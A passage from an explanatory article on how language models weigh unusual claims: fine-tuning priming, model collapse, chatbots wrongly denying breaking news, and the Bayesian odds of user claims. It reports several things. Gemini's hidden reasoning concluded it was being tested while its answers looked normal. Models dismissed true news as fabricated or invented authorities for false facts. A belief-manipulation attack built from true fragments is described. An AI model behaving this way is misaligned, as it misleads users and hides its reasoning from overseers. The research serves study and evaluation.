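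Sun and colleagues call the effect *priming*. They used 1,320 texts, ranging from plain facts to scrambled words, and each contained one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "haggis" or "Tajikistan". In each experiment they inserted one text into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of training data, then tested the model on unrelated openings with the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is". The priming score is

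average over the openings of (keyword's probability after training ÷ its probability before)

Suppose the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.01% to 1% for one opening and from 0.02% to 1% for another. The ratios are 100 and 50, so the score is 75. Errors can be rare even when the score is high, since "vermilion" would still appear in only one of every hundred answers.

The best predictor of priming was the keyword's probability in its text before training. Training on the text affected other answers when that probability was below about one in 1,000, but had very little effect on them when it was higher. Showing the model the text three times was enough to produce this pattern, even with 20 batches between showings. The pattern appeared in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, all small or old by current standards. It was much weaker when the researchers put the text in the prompt instead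 of training on it, which is another reason to supply an isolated odd fact through retrieval.

Two methods reduced priming. The first, *stepping-stone* rewriting, leads up to the surprising word through less surprising ones. For example, one text states that ripe bananas are vermilion. The rewritten version first says that they are bright red-orange instead of the typical yellow, then calls the colour vermilion, by which point the word is less unlikely. For the 48 texts that had primed the models most, this lowered the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the text. These reductions may be exaggerated because the texts were chosen for their high scores, and some would have scored lower on a second run anyway. But that alone wouldn't explain why stepping-stone rewriting also worked better than ordinary rewriting or adding the fact's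 consequences.

The second method, *ignore-k* pruning, cancels the largest changes that training made to the parameters. Cancelling the top 8% lowered priming in PaLM 2 by a median of 96%, left memorisation largely intact and did not worsen the model's predictions of Wikipedia text. Gemma and Llama also showed less priming. These results are surprising because the largest changes are usually the ones worth keeping, and Sun and colleagues can't explain why priming occurs or why the pruning reduces it. They report that the two methods reduce priming by 50% to 95% overall. However, nearly all their experiments added one text at a time, so these figures may not hold for a developer who wants to add thousands of atypical facts.

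### Correcting image errors with text alone

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's reliance on its prior without teaching it facts, as it seems to have done when Llama 3 8B learned to count letters. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to models that read images, fine-tuning them without any images.

Ling and colleagues first tested whether the models could see the unusual details at all. Three models answered each question about the unusual pictures in CDH-Bench eight times. For a picture of a chair floating in mid-air, about seven answers in eight put the chair on the floor and one had it floating. Across the test, the share of questions that the models got right at least once in eight attempts was 15 to 22 percentage points higher than the share they got right on a single attempt. The researchers conclude that the models take in the right evidence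 but usually answer according to what is typical.

Getting at least one right answer in eight attempts is weak evidence by itself, because the questions had four options and random guessing would do the same 90% of the time. A further check is more informative. Qwen3-VL-8B got 132 of 285 questions wrong, choosing the typical answer in 109 of them. When the prompt told it to describe the relevant detail before answering, it corrected 35 of the 132.

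To make training data, the researchers collected ordinary facts, such as the fact that strawberries are red. They asked the model about each fact ten times in each of three wordings to test how consistently it gave the usual answer. If it did so in at least 24 of the 30 trials, they replaced the usual value with an unusual one, such as blue, and had a language model describe a scene with a blue strawberry. They then used this description in place of the image in a training question.

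They kept only questions that the model got wrong and trained it in two stages. In the first stage, it learned from answers that followed the description, most of them from its own repeated attempts and the rest from a larger model. In the second stage, it received pairs of its own answers, one following the description and one following the prior, and training made the answer that followed the description more likely relative to the other. The training data totaled 7,830 items. Training changed only the language part of the model, not the part that processes images.

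| Qwen3-VL-8B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unusual images, three benchmarks | 66.8% | 80.4% |
| Typical answer given for unusual images | 31.5% | 18.2% |
| Accuracy on ordinary images, CDH-Bench | 94.2% | 94.0% |
| Accuracy on ordinary images, VLind-Bench | 91.6% | 91.9% |
| Accuracy on general image questions in English | 89.2% | 89.0% |

The trained model also beat the untrained 32-billion-parameter version, which scored 71.3% on the unusual images. The part of the model that processes images didn't change, so better image processing can't explain the gain. This is the study's strongest evidence that the model already had usable visual information before training and failed to follow it. Nearly all the remaining errors are still typical answers, so the training reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

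It is less clear how well the method would work on other material. Ling and colleagues took the categories of training facts from the same three benchmarks they used for testing, although they removed any overlapping objects. The method may work less well on medical scans, since Mayer and colleagues suspected that models blur some anatomical details during image processing, and text training can't restore those details. The unusual answer was also right in every training item. That could teach a model to prefer unusual answers in general, though the results on ordinary images show no clear sign of this.

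### Rare content lost over generations

Several of these methods train models on text that other models generated. Repeating this process can make models lose the uncommon facts that the developer wants to keep. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained each new model on the output of the previous one. Rare content disappeared first, and the later models produced narrower and less accurate text. The researchers called this *model collapse*.

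Simple sampling shows why rare content goes first. Suppose that one document in 10,000 states a certain fact, and that a model reproduces this frequency perfectly. If it generates 10,000 documents, the chance that none of them states the fact is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

If a model reproduces facts as often as they appear in its training data, a fact found in one document in 100 will almost certainly appear in a large set of documents it generates, but a much rarer fact may be missing. If the next model trains only on those documents, it can't learn the missing fact, and neither can later models trained the same way. Post-training can make a model exaggerate typical answers, and such a model will lose rare facts sooner.

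Keeping the original text prevents this. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data in each generation with adding the new data to it. Replacement led to collapse and accumulation avoided it, in language models as well as in models that generate images and molecules. They also proved a version of this for linear regression. With replacement, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. With accumulation, the newest data make up only 1/*i* of the total in generation *i*, and the error stays below

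1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times its first-generation value.

These results concern average error, which could stay low while a few rare facts vanish. Accumulation keeps the original text in the collection, but its share shrinks. After ten rounds that each add as much generated text as there was original text, the original is one eleventh of the total, so a developer may need to upsample it. EntiGraph and Active Reading avoid the worst conditions because they use a single round, generate every text from a real document and mix in ordinary pretraining text.

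### What to measure before and after training

A developer should run the same three tests on the model before and after training:

- **Accuracy on atypical facts.** Ask about the facts in wordings that the training text didn't use, including in reverse. Also include atypical facts that were absent from the training text. Improvement on these means that the model has changed how it weighs evidence, and hasn't only learned new facts.
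- **Accuracy on typical facts.** Use matched cases and close neighbours of the facts taught. After training on a text about vermilion bananas, ask about the colours of other fruit. Test unrelated skills as well, since WikiExpert lost accuracy in mathematics and programming.
- **False acceptance.** Present surprising claims that are false and count how often the model accepts them. For example, show it a hand with five fingers while the user says that there are six.

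The third test is needed to interpret the first. Suppose a model accepts 40% of true surprising claims and 10% of false ones before training, and 70% and 40% afterwards. It now gets many more unusual cases right, but only because it accepts surprising claims more readily, and it is no better at telling true ones from false ones. None of the training studies described here compares acceptance rates for true and false claims before and after training.

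The second test has to be large, as the arithmetic for unusual anatomy showed. Ling and colleagues measured a fall of 0.2 points on the ordinary half of CDH-Bench. With 300 pictures, a fall that small could easily be chance. But if it were real and only one picture in 1,000 were unusual, it would add far more errors than the training removed.

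## Deciding when a model should believe an unusual claim

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A few hours later, an editor at WIRED asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," and suggested that sensational headlines and social media had confused the user. Perplexity, a search service that writes out its answers, replied that no credible reporting supported the premise of the question. Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

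WIRED called the errors "expected behavior" because the training data for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, disputes this explanation in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly when the center's staff asked it the same question on 5 January. OpenAI probably didn't retrain the model in two days, so the Tow Center blames the automatic step that decides which questions need a search. Companies don't disclose how that step works. Perplexity told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as likely fraud and used less computation on it.

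One question on each of two days can't show whether ChatGPT's choices are erratic or whether OpenAI had fixed the problem in between. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after the editor did, found the error gone and suspected a patch. Either way, the system hadn't fetched the existing news reports, so the model never received the fact and couldn't have overwritten it. The first error was therefore a failure to search. The flat denial was a second error, which a model can make even when it can't search.

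### Out-of-date models and models that treat surprise as disproof

Text collected up to September 2024 contains no report of Maduro's capture in January 2026, whether or not it happened. The lack of a report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the odds that the capture happened. An out-of-date model could have answered that Maduro was president when its data ended and that it couldn't tell what had happened since. ChatGPT instead treated the lack of a report as evidence against the capture.

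However, if a current search found no reports of a president's capture, that would be strong evidence that the story was false, because every news site would report it within an hour.

Google's Gemini 3 went further and rejected evidence it was given. Its pretraining data ended in 2024. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy showed it news articles and images to convince it that the year was 2025. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that Gemini called the material fabricated and accused Karpathy of trying to trick it. It accepted the date and apologised once it had access to live information, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*.

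Access to live information didn't always resolve a model's doubts. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, the blogger jefftk (2026) describes asking Gemini 3 Pro who leads the US Department of War. The model searched and gave the right name, but in its thinking it had called the search results "alternate reality or satire". On another question, it concluded in its thinking that the results were simulated and that it was probably being tested. The final answers were nearly always reasonable, so a tester who read only those would have missed the problem.

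Gemini was suspicious because it gave too low a prior probability to dates later than its training data. Such dates are typical, because developers release a model months after its training data ends and people then use it for months or years. A developer can put the date in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message), but the date alone may not be enough. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* gives an example in which the system prompt had the correct date, and Gemini's thinking treated that date as a sign that a nonfiction newsletter about recent events was fiction. It would be safer to add that the training data is old and that the model should expect surprising news.

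### Telling improbable events from impossible ones

A model that rejects a claim just because it is surprising treats the improbable as impossible. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models distinguish the two. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word and counted how often a model gave the possible sentence a higher probability than the impossible one. The paper's text mentions 35 models, but its results table lists 40. All were base models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B on 154 English pairs of each kind, with one example of each.

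| "The cure for the disease was discovered by the …" | Type of comparison | Possible sentence preferred |
|---|---|---|
| doctor / stamp | Typical against impossible | 100% |
| doctor / medication | Typical against impossible but related to the topic | 98% |
| guest / stamp | Improbable against impossible | 79% |
| patient / medication | Both related to the topic | 79% |
| guest / medication | Only the impossible word related to the topic | 31% |

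In the last kind of comparison, the models preferred the possible sentence between 17% and 43% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. In a family of ten models ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, none rose above chance at any point in training, and the larger ones, if anything, got worse as training went on.

These scores don't show that the models believe a medication can discover a cure. The probability a model assigns to a sentence also depends on the sentence's topic and how common its words are, and "medication" often appears near "cure". The test covers only one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless thing does something only a living thing can do.

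Models' activations may nevertheless separate unusual events from impossible ones better than the probabilities they assign to sentences. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared activations for sentences about, for example, chilling a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or "yesterday" (inconceivable). The researchers computed a direction for each pair of categories, as for a steering vector, and classified new sentences by their position along it. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this method matched or beat sentence probability for every pair of categories tested. It also did so on misleading pairs from the human study that supplied Michaelov and colleagues' English sentences.

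The researchers then used three such directions to predict how many people would call an event possible. These examples are for Gemma-2-9B, which had the lowest score (17%) on the "guest" and "medication" type of comparison.

| "Someone is about to …" | People who said "possible" | Predicted from activations | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
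| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Sentence probability barely separates the four events, but the activations roughly follow people's judgements. During training, models learned to tell improbable events from impossible ones last, after they could already tell both from probable ones, so this is the distinction that a small or briefly trained model is most likely to lack.

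*Unpredictable But Expected* (Liu, Oh and Demberg, 2026) tested whether models take account of context that makes an odd event acceptable. One story describes Mary as a surprising person, then has her dig a hole with a fork. Readers find "fork" easier to process than "shovel" in this context. The models gave "fork" a higher probability when Mary was surprising than when she was boring, but they still gave "shovel" a higher probability than "fork". The researchers point out that this is partly because the probability is divided among many odd tools. A surprising person might dig with a fork, a ladle or a hubcap, so each gets a small share even if together they are more likely than a shovel.

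The researchers also asked GPT-5 and two Qwen models to think and then rate how well the odd word fitted. When the story explicitly described Mary as surprising, the models usually accepted the word, and only 8% of the summaries of their thinking concluded that it didn't fit. That share was 57% when the story was about a dream, and 88% when the only hint was a sentence structure that draws attention to the tool ("What she was digging the hole with was …"). Someone who gives a model an unusual fact should therefore state plainly that it is unusual and true. But people can also say this about false claims, so the model needs a way to judge how far to trust the person making the claim.

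### What a person's word is worth

Suppose a user says that they have a condition that affects one person in 10,000. That rate is the prior for a random person, but this user has said that they have the condition, so the model should not treat the rate as the probability that the claim is true.

The calculation also needs the number of people who would make the claim falsely. Suppose that everyone with the condition would mention it in this situation, and that one in a million people without it would claim to have it. Among a million people, 100 have the condition and say so, and about one other person says so falsely. The claim is true with odds of about 100 to 1. In general,

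odds that the claim is true = (people with the condition × share of them who say so) ÷ (people without it × share of them who say so)

The answer depends heavily on the last share, as these invented rates show.

| People without the condition who would claim it | False claims per million people | Odds that a claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10 to 1 |
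| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | Even |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 to 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 1 to 100 |

A rare claim is believable if people make it falsely less often than they make it truthfully. Few people would pretend to have a fused kidney just to ask which sports are safe, so a model should normally believe someone who mentions one. If the condition entitled people to a payment or a controlled drug, far more people would claim it falsely, and the claim would be much weaker evidence.

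Some false claims are honest mistakes. If a form gives a birth date that makes the applicant 112 years old, the date is probably a typing error, because far more people mistype a date than live to that age.

A check can raise the odds that an unusual claim is true. Suppose that one in 100 people without the condition would claim to have it, so that the odds are 1 to 100, and that 95% of real patients but only 1% of false claimants can produce a hospital letter. A letter is 95 times as likely if the claim is true, so it brings the odds to roughly even. A second check of the same strength would bring them to about 90 to 1, but only if it is independent of the first, which a copy of the same letter would not be.

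These calculations need a false-claim rate, which a developer will rarely know exactly. But a rough estimate is often enough, because the odds in the table range from 100 to 1 in favour to 100 to 1 against.

### False premises and pressure from users

Models also do harm when they accept false claims too readily. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, regularly tests leading chatbots on ten false claims from the news. It presents each claim as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and in an attempt to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025). According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, the chatbots repeated the false claim in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% a year later, while the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero.

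If the remaining answers all debunked the claim, debunking also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%, so quality declined, but the share did not double. Chatbots had begun searching the web that year. NewsGuard believed this improved some answers but made chatbots more likely to repeat falsehoods during breaking news, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). In January 2026, the month of Maduro's capture, the average for 11 chatbots was still above 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

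These audits contain only false claims, so a chatbot that denied every surprising story, including Maduro's capture, would get a perfect score. Matched cases for these audits would be true surprising claims from the same weeks, asked in the same three ways.

Other tests from 2026 had mixed results. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) found that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did so better than search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about fake content circulating online, even after Full Fact had published fact checks of it.

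A model can be misled even if it checks each piece of evidence. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes an attack made entirely of true fragments, arranged to suggest a rumour that none of them establishes. On average, commercial models accepted the rumour 74% of the time and open models 70%. The models filled the gaps with plausible links, for instance about the order of events or someone's intentions. A model should therefore also check whether the evidence would look any different if the claim were false.

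Searching twice can fail for a similar reason. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) measured how often models recommended something that doesn't exist after one model had written a post about it. Claude Opus 5 recommended it 15.3% of the time using the earlier evidence and 13.1% after searching again. The figures were 35.5% and 30.1% for GPT-5.5, and 75.8% and 72.6% for Qwen3-32B. A new search probably adds little when it leads back to the same false story.

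Repeating a claim more firmly usually adds no evidence, because people who are wrong insist too. If they insist as often as people who are right, the likelihood ratio is 1. Models may change their answers anyway. In arithmetic tests by Kawada and Kellis, models gave their own answers too little weight when a user or tool offered a different one. A tester can check for this by challenging a model's correct answer twice, first by insisting and then with a reliable document that shows something has changed. The model should change its answer only when given the document.

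Models can also go wrong by correcting users who haven't asked for it. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on statements such as "I believe that …", asking whether the speaker held that belief. The answer is yes even if the belief is false. GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when the belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. Newer models were right 95% of the time about another person's false beliefs but only 62.6% about the user's own, so they can evidently recognize that people believe false things. They seem to treat a user's statement of belief as a claim to check. A model that takes a patient's history needs to record what the patient believes, and can note separately that the evidence is against it.

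A model's stated reason for rejecting a claim is weak evidence too. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to adopt facts from their prompts. When the prompt contained a false fact, such a model could present it as its own knowledge, invent an authority for it and dismiss the true fact as outdated. Gemini 3 made the opposite error when it dismissed true news as fabricated. In both cases, the model's reason for rejecting the truth sounded reasonable.

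### Warnings that don't breed general doubt

Telling a model to be sceptical can lower its belief in true and false claims alike. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more specific warning avoids this. GPT-4o-mini rated 40 true and 240 false claims from 1 to 7 for believability. All the claims were about events after its training data ended. One prompt described common persuasion strategies, such as appealing to fear or borrowing authority. The full version added a reminder that using such a strategy doesn't make a claim false.

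| Average rating by GPT-4o-mini | True claims | False claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 4.03 | 3.25 | 0.77 |
| Strategies and reminder | 4.69 | 2.63 | 2.06 |

The full version raised belief in true claims and lowered belief in false ones. The reminder mattered most for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On claims for which this model reported no factual basis, the list of strategies alone cut the difference between its belief in true and false claims from 0.88 to 0.44, because it became more doubtful of true claims but not of false ones. With the reminder, the difference rose to 1.96.

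The gains may be smaller in ordinary use. GPT-4o wrote all the false claims, while the true ones came from news outlets and official sources, so the models may have learned to spot a style of writing. In a trial with 749 people, the same warning didn't significantly improve average judgement, though it did help with unfamiliar claims. A similar reminder about unusual claims might be to check surprising ones without assuming they're false.

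### Choosing a response

A model doesn't have to choose between believing a claim and denying it. It can also search, ask a question or give an answer that depends on whether the claim is true. Three questions help to decide:

1. **Who would know?** People are usually the best source on their own names, bodies and histories. News organisations are better sources for a public event, and a calculation is better for arithmetic.
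2. **What would each error cost?** If the only options are to accept or reject, accepting is better when the odds that the claim is true exceed the cost of accepting a false claim divided by the cost of rejecting a true one.
3. **Is a check available?** A search takes seconds, and one question to the user may settle the matter. The check should be independent of the original claim.

Whether a model should accept a claim depends on the harm each error would do as well as the odds that the claim is true. Suppose a user says that they have only one kidney and asks about a painkiller that can damage kidneys. If the model wrongly accepts the claim, the user avoids one painkiller unnecessarily, while if it wrongly rejects the claim, the user may lose kidney function. If wrongly rejecting it is 100 times worse, the model should accept the claim whenever the odds that it is true exceed 1 to 100.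 Suppose instead that a user says their doctor has approved a dose that would kill most people. If wrongly accepting this is 1,000 times worse than wrongly rejecting it, odds of 100 to 1 are still too low, and the prescriber should confirm the dose.

| Response | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The person would know, false claims are rare and believing one does little harm | A user with six fingers on one hand asks where to buy gloves |
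| Search | The claim is about a public or recent event | A user asks about the capture of a president |
| Ask | A mistake or ambiguity is likely, and the user can clear it up | A form gives an age of 112 |
| Answer conditionally | No check is available, but the answer is useful if the claim is true | A user without a scan to hand asks what a fused kidney means for surgery |
| Dispute | Strong evidence contradicts the claim, or a good search fails to find evidence that should exist | A user insists that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137 |

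None of the studies described here tests all five responses together. A developer could test them using matched true and false claims. The test could count unnecessary questions and searches as well as wrong answers, since a model that asks every user for proof would also be a poor model.

When a model disputes a claim, it should give its evidence and the date of that evidence, and not guess why the user is mistaken. If ChatGPT had been unable to search on 3 January, it could have said that its information ended in September 2024, that Maduro was president then, and that a news site would show whether that had changed.
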